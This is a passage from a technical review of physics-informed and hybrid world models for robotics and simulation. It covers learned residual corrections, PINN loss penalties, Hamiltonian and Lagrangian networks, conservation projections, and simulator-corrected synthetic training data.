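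They traced the instability to the mismatch that multi-step training addresses, in which a network trains on true states but later receives predicted ones. They ran the hybrid for a long time, used the accurate solver to compute the correct next step from each slightly wrong state, and retrained on the results. This greatly reduced the instability without a differentiable solver. The targets come from the accurate solver rather than the network, so this is not the feedback loop that causes model collapse.

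No such solver exists for a real object, because nobody can bend a real rope into the slightly wrong shape that a model has predicted and record what it does next. A hybrid trained on real data therefore has to learn to recover from its own errors through rollouts that start from recorded states. Patel and colleagues trained PGRD on rollouts of five steps, about half a second, and tested it on rollouts of 37. They did not compare this with one-step training, so the effect of the multi-step training is unknown.

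### Ropes, toys and a feather duster

PGRD represents a soft object as a few hundred or more points joined by springs. Before any network training, a derivative-free search fits five numbers for the whole object, including the springs' stiffness and damping and the friction with the ground. A network then learns to correct each point's velocity using the current motion, the recent past and the simulator's prediction.

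The training recordings come to about 3.4 minutes. Four depth cameras filmed a robot arm dragging, waving or poking six objects, and software tracked points on their surfaces. Patel and colleagues then predicted unseen four-second episodes from the first frame and the robot's movements, and measured how far the predicted points were from the real ones on average (in cm):

| Object | Springs, one stiffness | Springs, stiffness varies by place | GBND (data-driven) | PGND (data-driven) | PGRD |
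|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Paper | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Flag | 5.7 | 4.6 | 30.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Sloth toy | 3.2 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Feather duster | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Teddy bear | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

PGRD had the lowest error on all six objects. It beat the next best method by 0.2 to 0.7 cm, always less than the variation between its own test episodes, so its consistency across objects is better evidence than the result for any one object. The network's contribution is clearest on the duster, which has a rigid stem and soft feathers. Of the methods tested, only PGRD kept the stem straight while the feathers bent.

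The teddy bear is different because the robot pokes it instead of holding it, and in the spring model the bear slips out of the way. Both data-driven models came close to PGRD here, so PGRD's accuracy probably came almost entirely from its network, with little from its springs. A poor physical model can also make a hybrid less accurate. The simulated sloth has extra points inside it to stop it collapsing under its own weight. Without them, the hybrid's error was 3.8 cm, compared with 3.2 cm for the springs alone with the points.

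Threading a rope through a narrow slot with a robot was a better test of generalisation, because the training recordings contained no contact between rope and slot. The robot planned by simulating candidate movements and choosing those that brought the rope closest to its target. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with PGRD and in 2 of 10 with the fitted springs alone. The simulator already prevented the rope from passing through a solid edge, and the correction made the rope's path accurate enough to miss the edge. The team did not try a data-driven model on this task.

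### Physics for the motion, a renderer for the images

A policy that works from camera images needs a simulator that produces images as well as positions. A physics core can move the objects and a separate renderer can draw them, rather than having a video model generate the images. PGRD renders with Gaussian splatting, as PIN-WM did for rigid objects. In PGRD, the cloud of coloured blobs follows the simulated points, so it bends with the object while the colours stay fixed.

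With this arrangement, each object has a permanent state separate from the image. According to Wang and colleagues, common faults of generative world models include objects that appear or vanish without cause and geometry that drifts over long rollouts. An object made of simulated points can't vanish between frames, and a program can read its position directly instead of estimating it from a picture. The picture is cruder, though, because with fixed colours the object keeps its shading from the first frame even when it turns.

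The predicted images can only be as accurate as the predicted motion. PGRD's predicted silhouettes of the rope overlapped the real ones by only 40% of their combined area, compared with 32% for the plain spring model. A rope is so thin that an error of two or three centimetres is enough to separate the two silhouettes completely. Visual similarity scores are less sensitive to position errors. On one standard measure, PGRD and the springs with varying stiffness scored almost the same on the rope, 2.3 and 2.35, although their position errors were 2.6 cm and 3.5 cm.

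### Soft beams of other shapes

Engineers who design soft robots want to simulate a new shape before they make it. This requires a learned correction that works on shapes outside its training data. Cho and Chen (2026), in *RAFL*, tested this with silicone beams clamped at one end. They hung a weight from the free end to bend each beam, then released the beam so that it vibrated.

Cho and Chen's simulator divides a beam into small blocks of material. An earlier method, by Gao and colleagues, used one large network that took the state of the whole beam and output a force for every corner of every block, so it worked with only one mesh. RAFL applies the same small network separately at each sample point inside the material. The network takes as input how much the material is stretching, shearing and spinning there, and outputs a missing acceleration. The simulator multiplies this by the local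 mass to get a force and solves its usual equations. The training data were nine 1.4-second recordings of one beam, in which cameras tracked 32 markers. Cho and Chen trained the network on complete rollouts through the differentiable simulator.

They then used it on beams of other sizes without further training. As a comparison, they fitted the material's two elastic constants to the same recordings. The average marker errors on real beams, in millimetres, were:

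| Beam | Uncorrected simulator | Fitted elastic constants | RAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training beam, 10 × 3 × 3 cm | 1.90 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| Longer, 12 × 3 × 3 cm | 3.70 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Shorter, 8 × 3 × 3 cm | 1.63 | 2.03 | 1.05 |
| Thicker, 10 × 4 × 4 cm | 1.34 | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| Thinner, 10 × 2 × 2 cm | 6.57 | 5.78 | 3.54 |

Fitting the constants made the simulator worse on the shorter and thicker beams. The constants should depend on the silicone, not the beam's shape, but the fit also compensated for the simulator's other errors on the shape being fitted. The fitted stiffness was 234 kPa when both constants were free and 116 kPa when the team fixed the other at a plausible value. RAFL improved on the uncorrected simulator for every beam, but barely on the longer one, where the fitted constants did better than RAFL.

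Gao's method had the lowest error on the training beam, 0.52 mm. On a thinner beam, which the team simulated by squeezing the same mesh, its error was 7.5 mm, higher than the 5.8 mm without a correction. A network that takes the entire beam as input can learn where on that beam the errors occur, and those places change with the shape. The beams only vibrated freely, so the experiment doesn't cover soft robots that move themselves or touch things.

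### Correcting the command instead of the motion

*Contact-UAN* keeps the correction further from the physics than any of these systems. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, and its policy sends each one a target angle, which an idealised motor model in the simulator turns into a torque. The network adjusts the target before the motor model receives it, so it can change the motor torques but not the robot's masses, the contact forces for a given motion or the way the engine advances the body's motion in time.

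The team trained the network with PPO, rewarding corrections that made the simulated robot reproduce 480 milliseconds of recorded walking. This method trains on rollouts without needing the simulator's derivatives, so abrupt contacts cause no gradient problems. But the simulated robot has to start in the same state as the real one, which turned out to be difficult because the simulator's ground is slightly soft and the feet have to sink into it by the right amount to carry the robot's weight. Raising the simulated robot by 2 mm roughly halves the force under its feet.

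If the replay starts with the feet at the wrong depth, the network learns to compensate for that error instead of for the motors. The team therefore trained a separate estimator that infers the depth from the joint and balance sensors. To test how much the estimator mattered, they replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had altered motors. Policies trained with a poor estimate of foot depth stayed up for 20 seconds in 49.8% of trials. Policies trained with the better estimator did so in 96.7%, about the same as with the exact depth.

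The correction learned from walking also worked for running, whereas the drone's correction lost much of its value at higher speeds. On recordings of real running, the walking correction reduced the simulator's error in total torque by 69%. A policy trained in the corrected simulator ran as fast as one trained in the uncorrected simulator, with 20% less torque. At 3 m/s, the policy from the uncorrected simulator overheated the motors and triggered a safety shutdown, while the other kept running. The correction likely transferred because its network reads only each joint's speed and distance from its target over the last 60 milliseconds, and walking at varied step rates probably puts a motor through many of the same conditions as running.

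The same test with a stand-in robot included a purely data-driven world model that the team built to the RWM-U design. With five minutes of data, the hybrid produced policies that stayed up for the whole episode. With about 33 hours of data, about 400 times as much, the data-driven model produced policies that stayed up for 6.8% of the episode on average, or 38.2% when they started from a policy that could already walk. Policies from the uncorrected simulator stayed up for 32.6%. The team describes its version of RWM-U as a best effort and not a definitive benchmark, and a better-tuned one might narrow the gap.

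### When the network takes over

The block's deceleration, $2.45 + 0.5v$, can be split between friction and the network in infinitely many ways. The friction coefficient could be 0.25 with the network supplying $0.5v$, 0.20 with the network supplying $0.49 + 0.5v$, or even zero with the network supplying everything. All of these fit the recorded slides equally well, so the prediction error can't be used to detect that a parameter is wrong or that the physics has stopped contributing.

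The choice of $\mu$ matters when conditions change. If something presses down on the sliding block with a force equal to its weight, the friction doubles, and the real block, released at 1 m/s, stops after 9.6 cm. The model with $\mu = 0.20$ and a learned acceleration predicts 10.5 cm. The model with $\mu = 0$ predicts 18.0 cm, the same distance as without the added force. If that model's network output falls to zero above 1 m/s, the model also predicts that a block released at 2 m/s never slows down.

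A test by Cho and Chen shows how a learned correction can hide a wrong parameter. Before using real beams, they trained RAFL to imitate a second simulator that differed from the one being corrected only in its two elastic constants. Changing those two constants would have removed the error for every shape. The network instead learned to compensate for them, which cut the error from 4.4 mm to 0.06 mm on the training beam but only from 16.1 mm to 7.8 mm on a fish-tail shape it had not seen.

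The network's learned torques can also include forces that should be modeled separately. The system by Dou and colleagues predicts both the motor torques and the outside force on the arm's hand, but in the version they adopted, only the torques drive the simulated arm. When the arm holds a weight, the learned torque has to include the weight's pull, so it no longer represents the motors alone. They also tried the physically correct version, which applies the outside force separately, but its predictions were worse. On one arm, the largest joint error rose from 2.5 to 6.9 degrees. They think small errors in the simulator's geometry and masses are the cause.

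The usual way to limit all this is to penalise the size of the residual during training, as RAFL does. If the missing deceleration is $m$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the training loss for one step is

$$(m - r)^2 + \lambda r^2$$

which is smallest at $r = m/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the network supplies 91% of the missing drag. Even with training data up to 2 m/s, a block released at that speed then slides 65.8 cm in the model instead of 64.6 cm. A large penalty would throw away most of the correction.

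A very small penalty on the residual barely reduces accuracy but still determines how the deceleration is divided between friction and the network. Among all the splits that fit the slides from 1 m/s, it selects the one with the smallest residual, which here has $\mu = 0.275$. The friction term then accounts for as much of the deceleration as it can, but $\mu$ is above its true value because the term also absorbs the average drag. If the network's output falls to zero above 1 m/s, this model predicts 73.7 cm for the slide from 2 m/s, while the model with the true $\mu$ predicts 79.2 cm. Fitting the parameters first and training the network afterwards, as PGRD does, has much the same effect.

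Designers also restrict the network directly. RAFL's network has to output zero when the material is at rest, undeformed and unloaded. PGRD scales its corrections down by a factor of ten. *Contact-UAN* caps each correction, penalises abrupt changes in it and gives the network few inputs. A cap or a required zero applies in every state, whereas a penalty alone does little to restrain the network in states missing from the training data.

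These measures all favour the known equations over the network, which makes sense only if the equations are roughly right. Dou and colleagues added a learned correction to the textbook rule that a motor's torque is proportional to its current. On one arm, the average joint error was 0.49 degrees with this hybrid and 0.30 degrees when the network predicted the whole torque. The rule describes these motors so poorly that fitting it to the data gave a negative slope for two of the joints, meaning that more current would produce less torque.

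## Physical laws as training penalties and as built-in structure

Soft constraints use the known equations only during training, and hard constraints build a law into the network's design. A hybrid model solves the known equations at every step, even after training ends.

### A loss term that needs no measurements

The standard form of the penalty comes from physics-informed neural networks, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis described in 2019. For the sliding block, such a network takes a time $t$ and outputs the position $\hat{x}(t)$. Suppose a camera has recorded positions $x_i$ at $N$ moments $t_i$. The loss is

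$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{x}(t_i) - x_i\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{d^2\hat{x}}{dt^2}(t_j) + \mu g\right)^2$$

The first sum is the data error. The bracket in the second sum is the equation error, which is zero when the predicted block slows at exactly $\mu g$. Papers usually call this the residual, but it is different from the residual that a hybrid's network learns. Automatic differentiation gives the second derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. The second sum uses no measured positions, so the $M$ times $t_j$ can be any moments of the slide, including those the camera didn't record.

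A world model can use the same term one step at a time. The developer picks any speed $v_t$, has the network predict the next one, and penalises $(\hat{v}_{t+1} - v_t + \mu g\,\Delta t)^2$. This needs no recording of the true outcome, so the speed can come from one of the model's own rollouts. A network whose recorded slides are all at 1 m/s can therefore also train at 2 m/s.

If the law is incomplete, the network learns a compromise between the law and the data. In the oily table example, the real block slows at $2.45 + 0.5v$ m/s², but the engineer's equation contains only the 2.45. At 1 m/s the recorded deceleration is 2.95. With $\lambda = 1$ and as many checks of the equation as measurements, the loss is smallest when the network predicts 2.70. At 2 m/s there are no recordings to correct for the missing drag, so the network learns 2.45 although the true value is 3.45, a larger error than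 at 1 m/s.

### Low loss, wrong answer

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the method on problems with known solutions. In the simplest, a sine wave travels at a constant speed $\beta$ without changing shape:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

The network received the wave at time zero, the equation, and the condition that the solution have the same value at both ends of the interval, but no later measurements. It found the solution for slow waves. At $\beta = 20$ its relative error was 75%, and at $\beta = 40$ it was 96%, which is hardly better than predicting zero everywhere. Changing the weight $\lambda$ did not fix this. A smaller weight made training easier, but the result then violated the equation.

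The network was large enough for the task, because it succeeded with a different training schedule. When the team started with a slow wave and raised $\beta$ in stages, the error at $\beta = 30$ fell from 90% to 2%. On a second problem, which combined diffusion with a chemical reaction, they trained on successive short time intervals and used the state at the end of each as the starting state for the next. That cut the error from 94% to about 2%.

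A small equation error shows that a predicted motion is possible, but not that it will happen, because many motions can satisfy the same equation. A flat line satisfies the wave equation exactly, since all its derivatives are zero. Only the starting wave rules it out, and training has to carry that information forward to later times. Likewise, the block's slide satisfies the friction law whatever its release speed.

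Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed training failures on the shape of the loss, which the penalty makes rugged and hard to descend. Researchers spent the next few years designing new architectures and sampling schemes to address this. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the failures to numerical precision instead. The usual optimiser stops when its updates fall below $10^{-7}$, and single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a relative change that small, so training ended early on a nearly flat stretch of the loss. When they continued training a failed network in double precision, the loss fell only slightly further but the error dropped steeply.

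They compared average relative errors on four standard problems:

| Problem | Plain method, single precision | Plain method, double precision | Best specialised method, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling wave ($\beta = 50$) | 69% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Vibrating string | 27% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Allen–Cahn (moving boundaries) | 97% | 1.6% | 10.9% |

Four specialised methods did better than the plain method in double precision on the reaction problem, although the paper's text claims that the plain method beat them all. Still, much of the earlier trouble evidently came from using single precision. The test problems are also easy ones, with a single correct equation and no contact. A developer who watches only the loss could miss a failure, since the single-precision network on the travelling wave had a loss of about 0.013 and an error of 69%.

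### Penalties in robot learning

Newton's laws don't apply directly to the pixels a video model outputs, so some developers base their penalties on things that are easier to extract from video. In *RoboScape*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their world model physics-informed, but its loss contains no equation of motion. The model predicts robot video from earlier frames and the robot's actions, and its training adds two kinds of terms to the usual image loss. One trains the model to predict a depth map alongside each image. The others track points on moving objects, penalise any change in the model's encoding of a point as it moves, and give more weight to image errors along its path. A block that sped up without being pushed would satisfy these terms, provided that its depth was right and its corners kept their appearance.

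In the ablation, averaged over five runs, a measure of how strongly the predicted video depends on the robot's actions was 3.4 with all the terms and 1.9 with none. Most of the increase came from the tracked points. Depth error did not improve (0.378 with the terms and 0.371 without, a difference well inside the variation between runs), and image accuracy barely changed.

Shang and colleagues also trained policies on the generated video, in simulation. On a lifting task, policies trained on 200 generated recordings succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 92% for policies trained on 200 real ones. On the harder LIBERO tasks, adding 800 generated recordings to 200 real ones raised average success from 65% to 79%. The actions and starting images came from existing recordings, so the model didn't have to produce new behaviour. The team did not train policies on video from a version of the model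 without the extra terms, so those terms may not have contributed to the gain.

In *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models*, Mao and Ruchkin (2024) compress each image into a code, from which another network estimates a physical state, such as a cart's position. Exact labels are rarely available for real images, so they train that network on rough intervals, each covering 1–10% of the possible range. Equations of known form, with adjustable parameters, then predict the next state. Mao and Ruchkin report lower prediction errors than purely data-driven models on a cart with a pole, a lunar lander and a racing car.

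Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, put the penalty on the policy instead. Their method, PIPER, uses the equation of motion of a robot arm, $M\ddot{q} + b = \tau$, where $b$ collects the gravity, rotation and contact terms. The simulator supplies $M$ and $b$ at every state. A small network $\Phi$ predicts the acceleration that a torque will cause, and the policy's objective loses

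$$\lambda\,\|M\,\Phi(s,\tau) + b - \tau\|^2$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.01 or less. In simulated reaching, one standard algorithm's final error fell from 7.6 mm to 2.2 mm, and it needed 13,250 steps instead of 24,250 to reach 95% success. In a task where the arm has to knock an object to a target beyond its reach, success rose from 85% to 92% and the final error fell from 50 mm to 20 mm. The extra computation added 15–20% to training time. The paper also says when each policy reached 95% success on the sliding task, which is hard to square with those final rates.

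It is less clear why the penalty works. Chandra and colleagues say it measures whether an action is physically consistent, but a motor cannot apply a torque that breaks the equation of motion, because the arm accelerates to match. If $\Phi$ were perfect and $b$ exact, the penalty would be zero for every torque. Its size therefore reflects the error in $\Phi$, and it probably steers the policy towards torques whose effect the network predicts well, much as RWM-U's uncertainty penalty does. The contact tasks have further penalties, such as one for violating the sliding-friction law, which could work differently. All the tests ran in MuJoCo, which also supplied the masses and friction for the penalty. Chandra and colleagues leave open what happens when a real robot's values differ.

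### A network that outputs an energy

To see how a network can obey a law whatever its weights, put the half-kilogram block on an air table, where friction is negligible, and attach it to a spring of stiffness $k = 50$ N/m. Let $q$ be its distance from the rest position and $p = mv$ its momentum. The total energy, written as a function of position and momentum, is called the Hamiltonian:

$$H(q,p) = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}kq^2$$

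Hamilton's equations give the motion from the slopes of this function:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

For the block, the left equation gives the velocity $p/m$ and the right one gives the spring force $-kq$. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) replaced $H$ with a network $\hat{H}$ that takes position and momentum and outputs a single number. The model differentiates that number to predict the rates of change. Training compares these predictions with the recorded rates, so it requires no energy measurements.

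The network's energy then stays constant along any motion it predicts:

$$\frac{d\hat{H}}{dt} = \frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt}$$

$$\phantom{\frac{d\hat{H}}{dt}} = \frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial q}\frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial p}\frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial q} = 0$$

The first line is the chain rule and the second substitutes Hamilton's equations. The terms cancel for every state and every setting of the weights, so an untrained network conserves its energy too.

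The proof treats time as continuous, but a program advances in steps. The simplest solver updates position and speed from their old values. For this spring and a step of 10 milliseconds, that multiplies the energy by 1.01 at each step, so after one second the block has 2.7 times the energy it started with, even with a perfect $H$. Updating the speed first and then using the new speed to move the block keeps the energy within about 5% of its starting value indefinitely. *FINDE* (2022) lists such time-step errors as a weakness of many energy-based networks. Greydanus and colleagues avoided them with a very accurate solver.

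They compared the Hamiltonian network with a plain one that predicts the rates of change directly. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths except for the last row, which is in millionths:

| System | Error in the rates, plain | Error in the rates, Hamiltonian | Energy error in rollouts, plain | Energy error in rollouts, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring, simulated | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
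| Pendulum, simulated | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Pendulum, real | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies, simulated | 30 | 2.8 | 63,000 | 39 |

The two networks fit the simulated spring and pendulum data equally well and differed only in rollouts. There, the plain network's small errors added or removed energy at each step, so the motion spiraled away. Both networks struggled with three orbiting bodies.

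On the real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's error in the rates of change was nearly three times the plain network's, because the pendulum has some friction, which the Hamiltonian network cannot represent.

### Friction and the slope that isn't there

An energy-conserving network may appear to fit the motion of a sliding block perfectly. Constant friction slows the block at 2.45 m/s², as a gentle uphill slope would. If all the training data show blocks sliding forwards, the network can learn a potential energy that rises by 1.23 joules per metre. It then reproduces the slide from 1 m/s exactly until the block stops at 20.4 cm. After that, the predicted block slides back instead of staying at rest, and passes the release point at 1 m/s.

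Slides in the opposite direction would expose the mistake, since friction slows the block both ways and a slope speeds it up one way. To fit them, the model needs a term outside the energy:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial\hat{H}}{\partial q} + F(q,p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat{H}}{dt} = F\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

Restricting the output of $F$, as DynaMimic does with its contact forces, restores a weaker guarantee. If $F$ always opposes the motion, the energy can fall but never rise. A motor needs its own term because it can add energy.

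### Lagrangian networks

Momentum can be awkward to record, because it depends on masses that the engineer may not know. Lagrangian networks work from positions and velocities instead. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, $L = T - V$, and it determines the motion through the Euler–Lagrange equation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{q}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$$

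A Lagrangian network outputs $L$. With one coordinate, expanding the left side and solving for the acceleration gives

$$\ddot{q} = \left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \dot{q}^2}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} - \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial q\,\partial \dot{q}}\,\dot{q}\right)$$

For the block on the spring, the first factor is $1/m$ and the second is $-kq$. In a learned model, the first factor can cause problems: if the network's curvature in $\dot{q}$ is close to zero, the block has almost no effective mass and its acceleration becomes extremely large. Some designs therefore have the network output a mass that is positive by construction, along with a separate potential energy. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) extended the approach to general systems soon after the Hamiltonian version appeared.

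Different Lagrangians can describe the same motion. Doubling $L$ or adding $q\dot{q}$ to it leaves the motion unchanged. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) attributes the difference between a learned Lagrangian and the textbook one to this kind of ambiguity. So an engineer shouldn't read masses or energies directly from such a network.

A Lagrangian that doesn't change with time also conserves an energy, so the basic version has the same trouble with friction. Letting $L$ depend on time removes the requirement that energy be conserved. For example, multiplying the spring's Lagrangian by $e^{ct/m}$ gives exactly the motion of a block with a drag force of $-cv$.

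### Projecting onto a conserved quantity

If the developer already knows what the system conserves, the network can predict the rates of change freely and a formula can then remove the part that would alter the conserved quantity. *ConCerNet* (2023) does this. If $f$ is the network's prediction and $\nabla H$ the direction in which $H$ rises fastest, the corrected rate is

$$\tilde{f} = f - \frac{\nabla H\cdot f}{\|\nabla H\|^2}\,\nabla H$$

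Taking the product of both sides with $\nabla H$ gives zero, so $H$ stays constant.

In units where the block's mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1, the state (position and velocity) moves around a circle at one radian per unit time, and the radius fixes the energy. At position 0.6 and velocity 0.8, the true rates of change are $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the network predicts $(0.85, -0.58)$, the circle would slowly widen. The projection corrects this prediction to about $(0.82, -0.62)$, which keeps the state on the circle but moves it around 2.8% too fast. If the error were the same all the way round, the prediction would be half a turn ahead after about 18 turns, though its energy would still be correct.

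When the system conserves several quantities, the formula removes several directions. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) uses a version that still works if two of the quantities are equivalent. Both this method and *ConCerNet* can also learn the conserved quantity from data, but then the projection guarantees only that the learned quantity stays constant, whether or not the real system conserves it.

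Developers can also project the model's final output onto the nearest values that satisfy a conservation law. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) does this for fluids, adjusting the predicted velocities so that total momentum or energy is correct. This turns a soft constraint on those totals into a hard one, an option that also matters for atmospheric models. When the total is a simple sum over a uniform grid, the smallest adjustment adds the same amount to every point, so correcting for one bad prediction also changes points that were right.

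### Where the Hamiltonian advantage comes from

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, asked which part of the built-in structure made the predictions better. They used simulated pendulums, some with rigid links and some with springs, and tested rollouts 20 times as long as those in training.

A Hamiltonian network conserves $\hat{H}$, its own learned energy, but the true energy $H$ may still change. Training matches only the slopes of $\hat{H}$, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in its value. In experiments, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than plain networks with the same rollout error, and in both kinds the violation grew steadily with time.

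They then tested the rest of the Hamiltonian structure. Hamilton's equations preserve areas in the space of positions and momenta, so a cluster of nearby states can change shape but cannot shrink or expand overall. The team trained a plain network with a penalty that pushed it towards this property. Predictions did not improve, and for larger systems the networks that preserved area best sometimes predicted worse.

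What helped was much simpler. A plain network outputs the rate of change of position and that of velocity as separate numbers, although the first of these *is* the velocity. Gruver and colleagues had the network output only the acceleration:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = A(q, v)$$

With this change, the plain network matched the Hamiltonian one on many of the systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better on pendulums described by joint angles, where the energy formula is much shorter than the acceleration formula and so is easier to learn. On pendulums with drag, the acceleration network did nearly as well as a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term, with a fraction of the parameters.

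The same study also tested simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, where feet hit the ground and motors add energy. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain networks on every robot because they could not fit the training data well. The acceleration network clearly did best. These results matter more for robotics than the pendulum results do.

The finding explains less about the original 2019 comparison. Greydanus and colleagues' network did not separate kinetic from potential energy, so it lacked the explicit link between position and velocity. It still kept the energy far steadier than a plain network did on the simulated spring and the two-body problem. The conservation law may well have helped on small frictionless systems. On two of three further systems, a plain network did best, ahead of the acceleration network.

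The acceleration network also builds in a hard constraint that position changes at the rate given by velocity. This holds for a block with friction, a colliding foot or a falling robot.

### Molecules and forces without an energy

Energy conservation matters more for molecules, because a simulation may run for millions of steps with no measurement to correct it. Chemists increasingly use networks to predict the forces on atoms, since a quantum-mechanical calculation at every step takes too long. Traditionally, the network predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the program differentiates that energy to get the forces. This requires a backward pass through the network, which typically doubles or triples the computation per step. Some newer models skip this pass and predict the forces directly.

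When a network predicts forces directly, those forces need not be the slopes of any energy. Suppose a carbon dioxide molecule bends in two directions at once, so that its carbon atom circles the molecule's axis once every 50 femtoseconds or so. A force that comes from an energy does no net work over a full circle. But suppose the network's force has a small error along the direction of motion, only 0.1% as large as the force that pulls the atom back to the axis. Each lap then adds $2\pi \times 0.001$, or about 0.6%, to the energy of the motion. The energy doubles after about 110 laps, or 5.5 picoseconds, even though the average force error looks negligible throughout. Simulations commonly run for nanoseconds.

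Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti tested direct-force models in *The dark side of the forces* (2024). Molecular dynamics simulations were unstable, and searches for the most stable arrangement of atoms did not converge properly. They also concluded that models learn energy conservation from data much less readily than rotational symmetry, the rule that turning a molecule turns its forces with it. A thermostat, which holds a simulation's temperature steady, can remove surplus energy, but it acts on all the atoms, while the error may add energy to only some of their motions.

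One proposal is to use both kinds of force, computing the fast direct force at every step and occasionally correcting it with the force derived from an energy. If the derived force takes three times as much compute as the direct one and the program computes it every eighth step, the average compute per step is about 1.4 times that of direct forces alone, instead of 3 times with the derived force at every step.

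Gruver and colleagues found energy conservation of little use, but they measured how closely a rollout followed the true path. Chemists usually want averages, such as a temperature or a diffusion rate, and rarely need the exact path of each atom, which is unpredictable over long times anyway. A force field with a slightly wrong energy function gives slightly wrong averages, while one that heats the sample without limit eventually gives no usable averages.

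### Far from the training data

A law imposed as a soft constraint holds in states unlike the training data only if the developer also checked the equation in those states during training. Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress that even a large dataset does not guarantee that the network obeys the law. A penalty applied only at speeds up to 2 m/s does not constrain the network at 5 m/s, where it extrapolates like any other network. Small violations remain even inside the checked range, and they can add up over a rollout.

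A hard constraint holds everywhere, apart from numerical solver errors, but a general law like conservation of energy is consistent with many different motions. For example, a Hamiltonian network trained only on springs stretched by up to 10 cm might learn a potential energy that levels off beyond that distance. If a block leaves the centre at 2 m/s, the real spring stops it at 20 cm and pulls it back. The predicted block passes 10 cm at 1.7 m/s and continues at that speed forever, with its learned energy exactly constant.

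A plain network with a penalty could do better in this case. If the developer knows the spring's full equation, $\ddot{q} = -kq/m$, and penalizes violations of it at stretches of up to 20 cm, the network learns to bring the block back without any long stretches in its data. The penalty supplies a specific law with its numbers, while the Hamiltonian structure requires only that some energy exists. A developer can also add the same penalty to a Hamiltonian network. If the full equation is accurate, though, it is usually simpler to solve it at every step, as a hybrid does.

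The equation error needs no measurements, so a developer can also compute it while the trained model runs. As the escaping block passes 10 cm, the model's predicted acceleration drops to zero, while the spring equation gives 10 m/s² towards the centre. A program that compared the two could stop the rollout there, before any policy learned from it.

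## Checking and correcting generated data with a physics simulator

A physics simulator can also test or repair whole examples after a model generates them, so that only examples that pass or have been repaired enter the training set. The generator can be a plain network with no built-in physics, and the simulator can be a standard engine that doesn't compute derivatives.

For a sliding block, the simulator runs a slide from the same release speed as the generated one. A filter discards the generated slide if the two disagree, while a repair replaces it with the simulated slide. Repairing a human motion is harder because the generated example lists only poses, and the simulator requires the joint torques that would produce them as input. The usual solution is to have a controller try to imitate the motion inside the simulator and to record how the simulated body moves. If a foot sinks into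 the floor in the generated motion, it stays on top of the floor in the recording.

### What an ideal correction would do

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, worked out how much correcting generated data could help against model collapse. They start with $n$ real examples and a model trained on them. In each round, the current model generates $\lambda n$ examples, a correction step changes them, and the model trains further on the corrected examples and the original real ones.

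In the theory, the correction acts on the whole distribution of generated examples:

$$\pi_\gamma\, p_\theta = \frac{p_\theta + \gamma\, p_{\theta^*}}{1+\gamma}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution the current model generates, $p_{\theta^*}$ is the best distribution a model of this type could generate, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. Nothing changes when $\gamma = 0$, while at $\gamma = 1$ half of the corrected examples come from the current model and half from the best one.

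Suppose a model's slides have drifted until they stop 1 cm short on average, and $\lambda = 1$, so that real and generated slides each make up half of the training set. Ignoring sampling noise, the next model's slides stop 0.5 cm short on average without correction. With $\gamma = 1$, the corrected slides are only 0.5 cm short on average, so the next model's are 0.25 cm short. With $\gamma = 3$, the next model's are 0.125 cm short. The correction divides the error passed to the next round by $1+\gamma$.

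The theorem extends this to a general class of models. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters after $t$ rounds. With high probability,

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| \le \tau \sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(\frac{\rho}{1+\gamma}\right)^i + \left(\frac{\rho}{1+\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|$$

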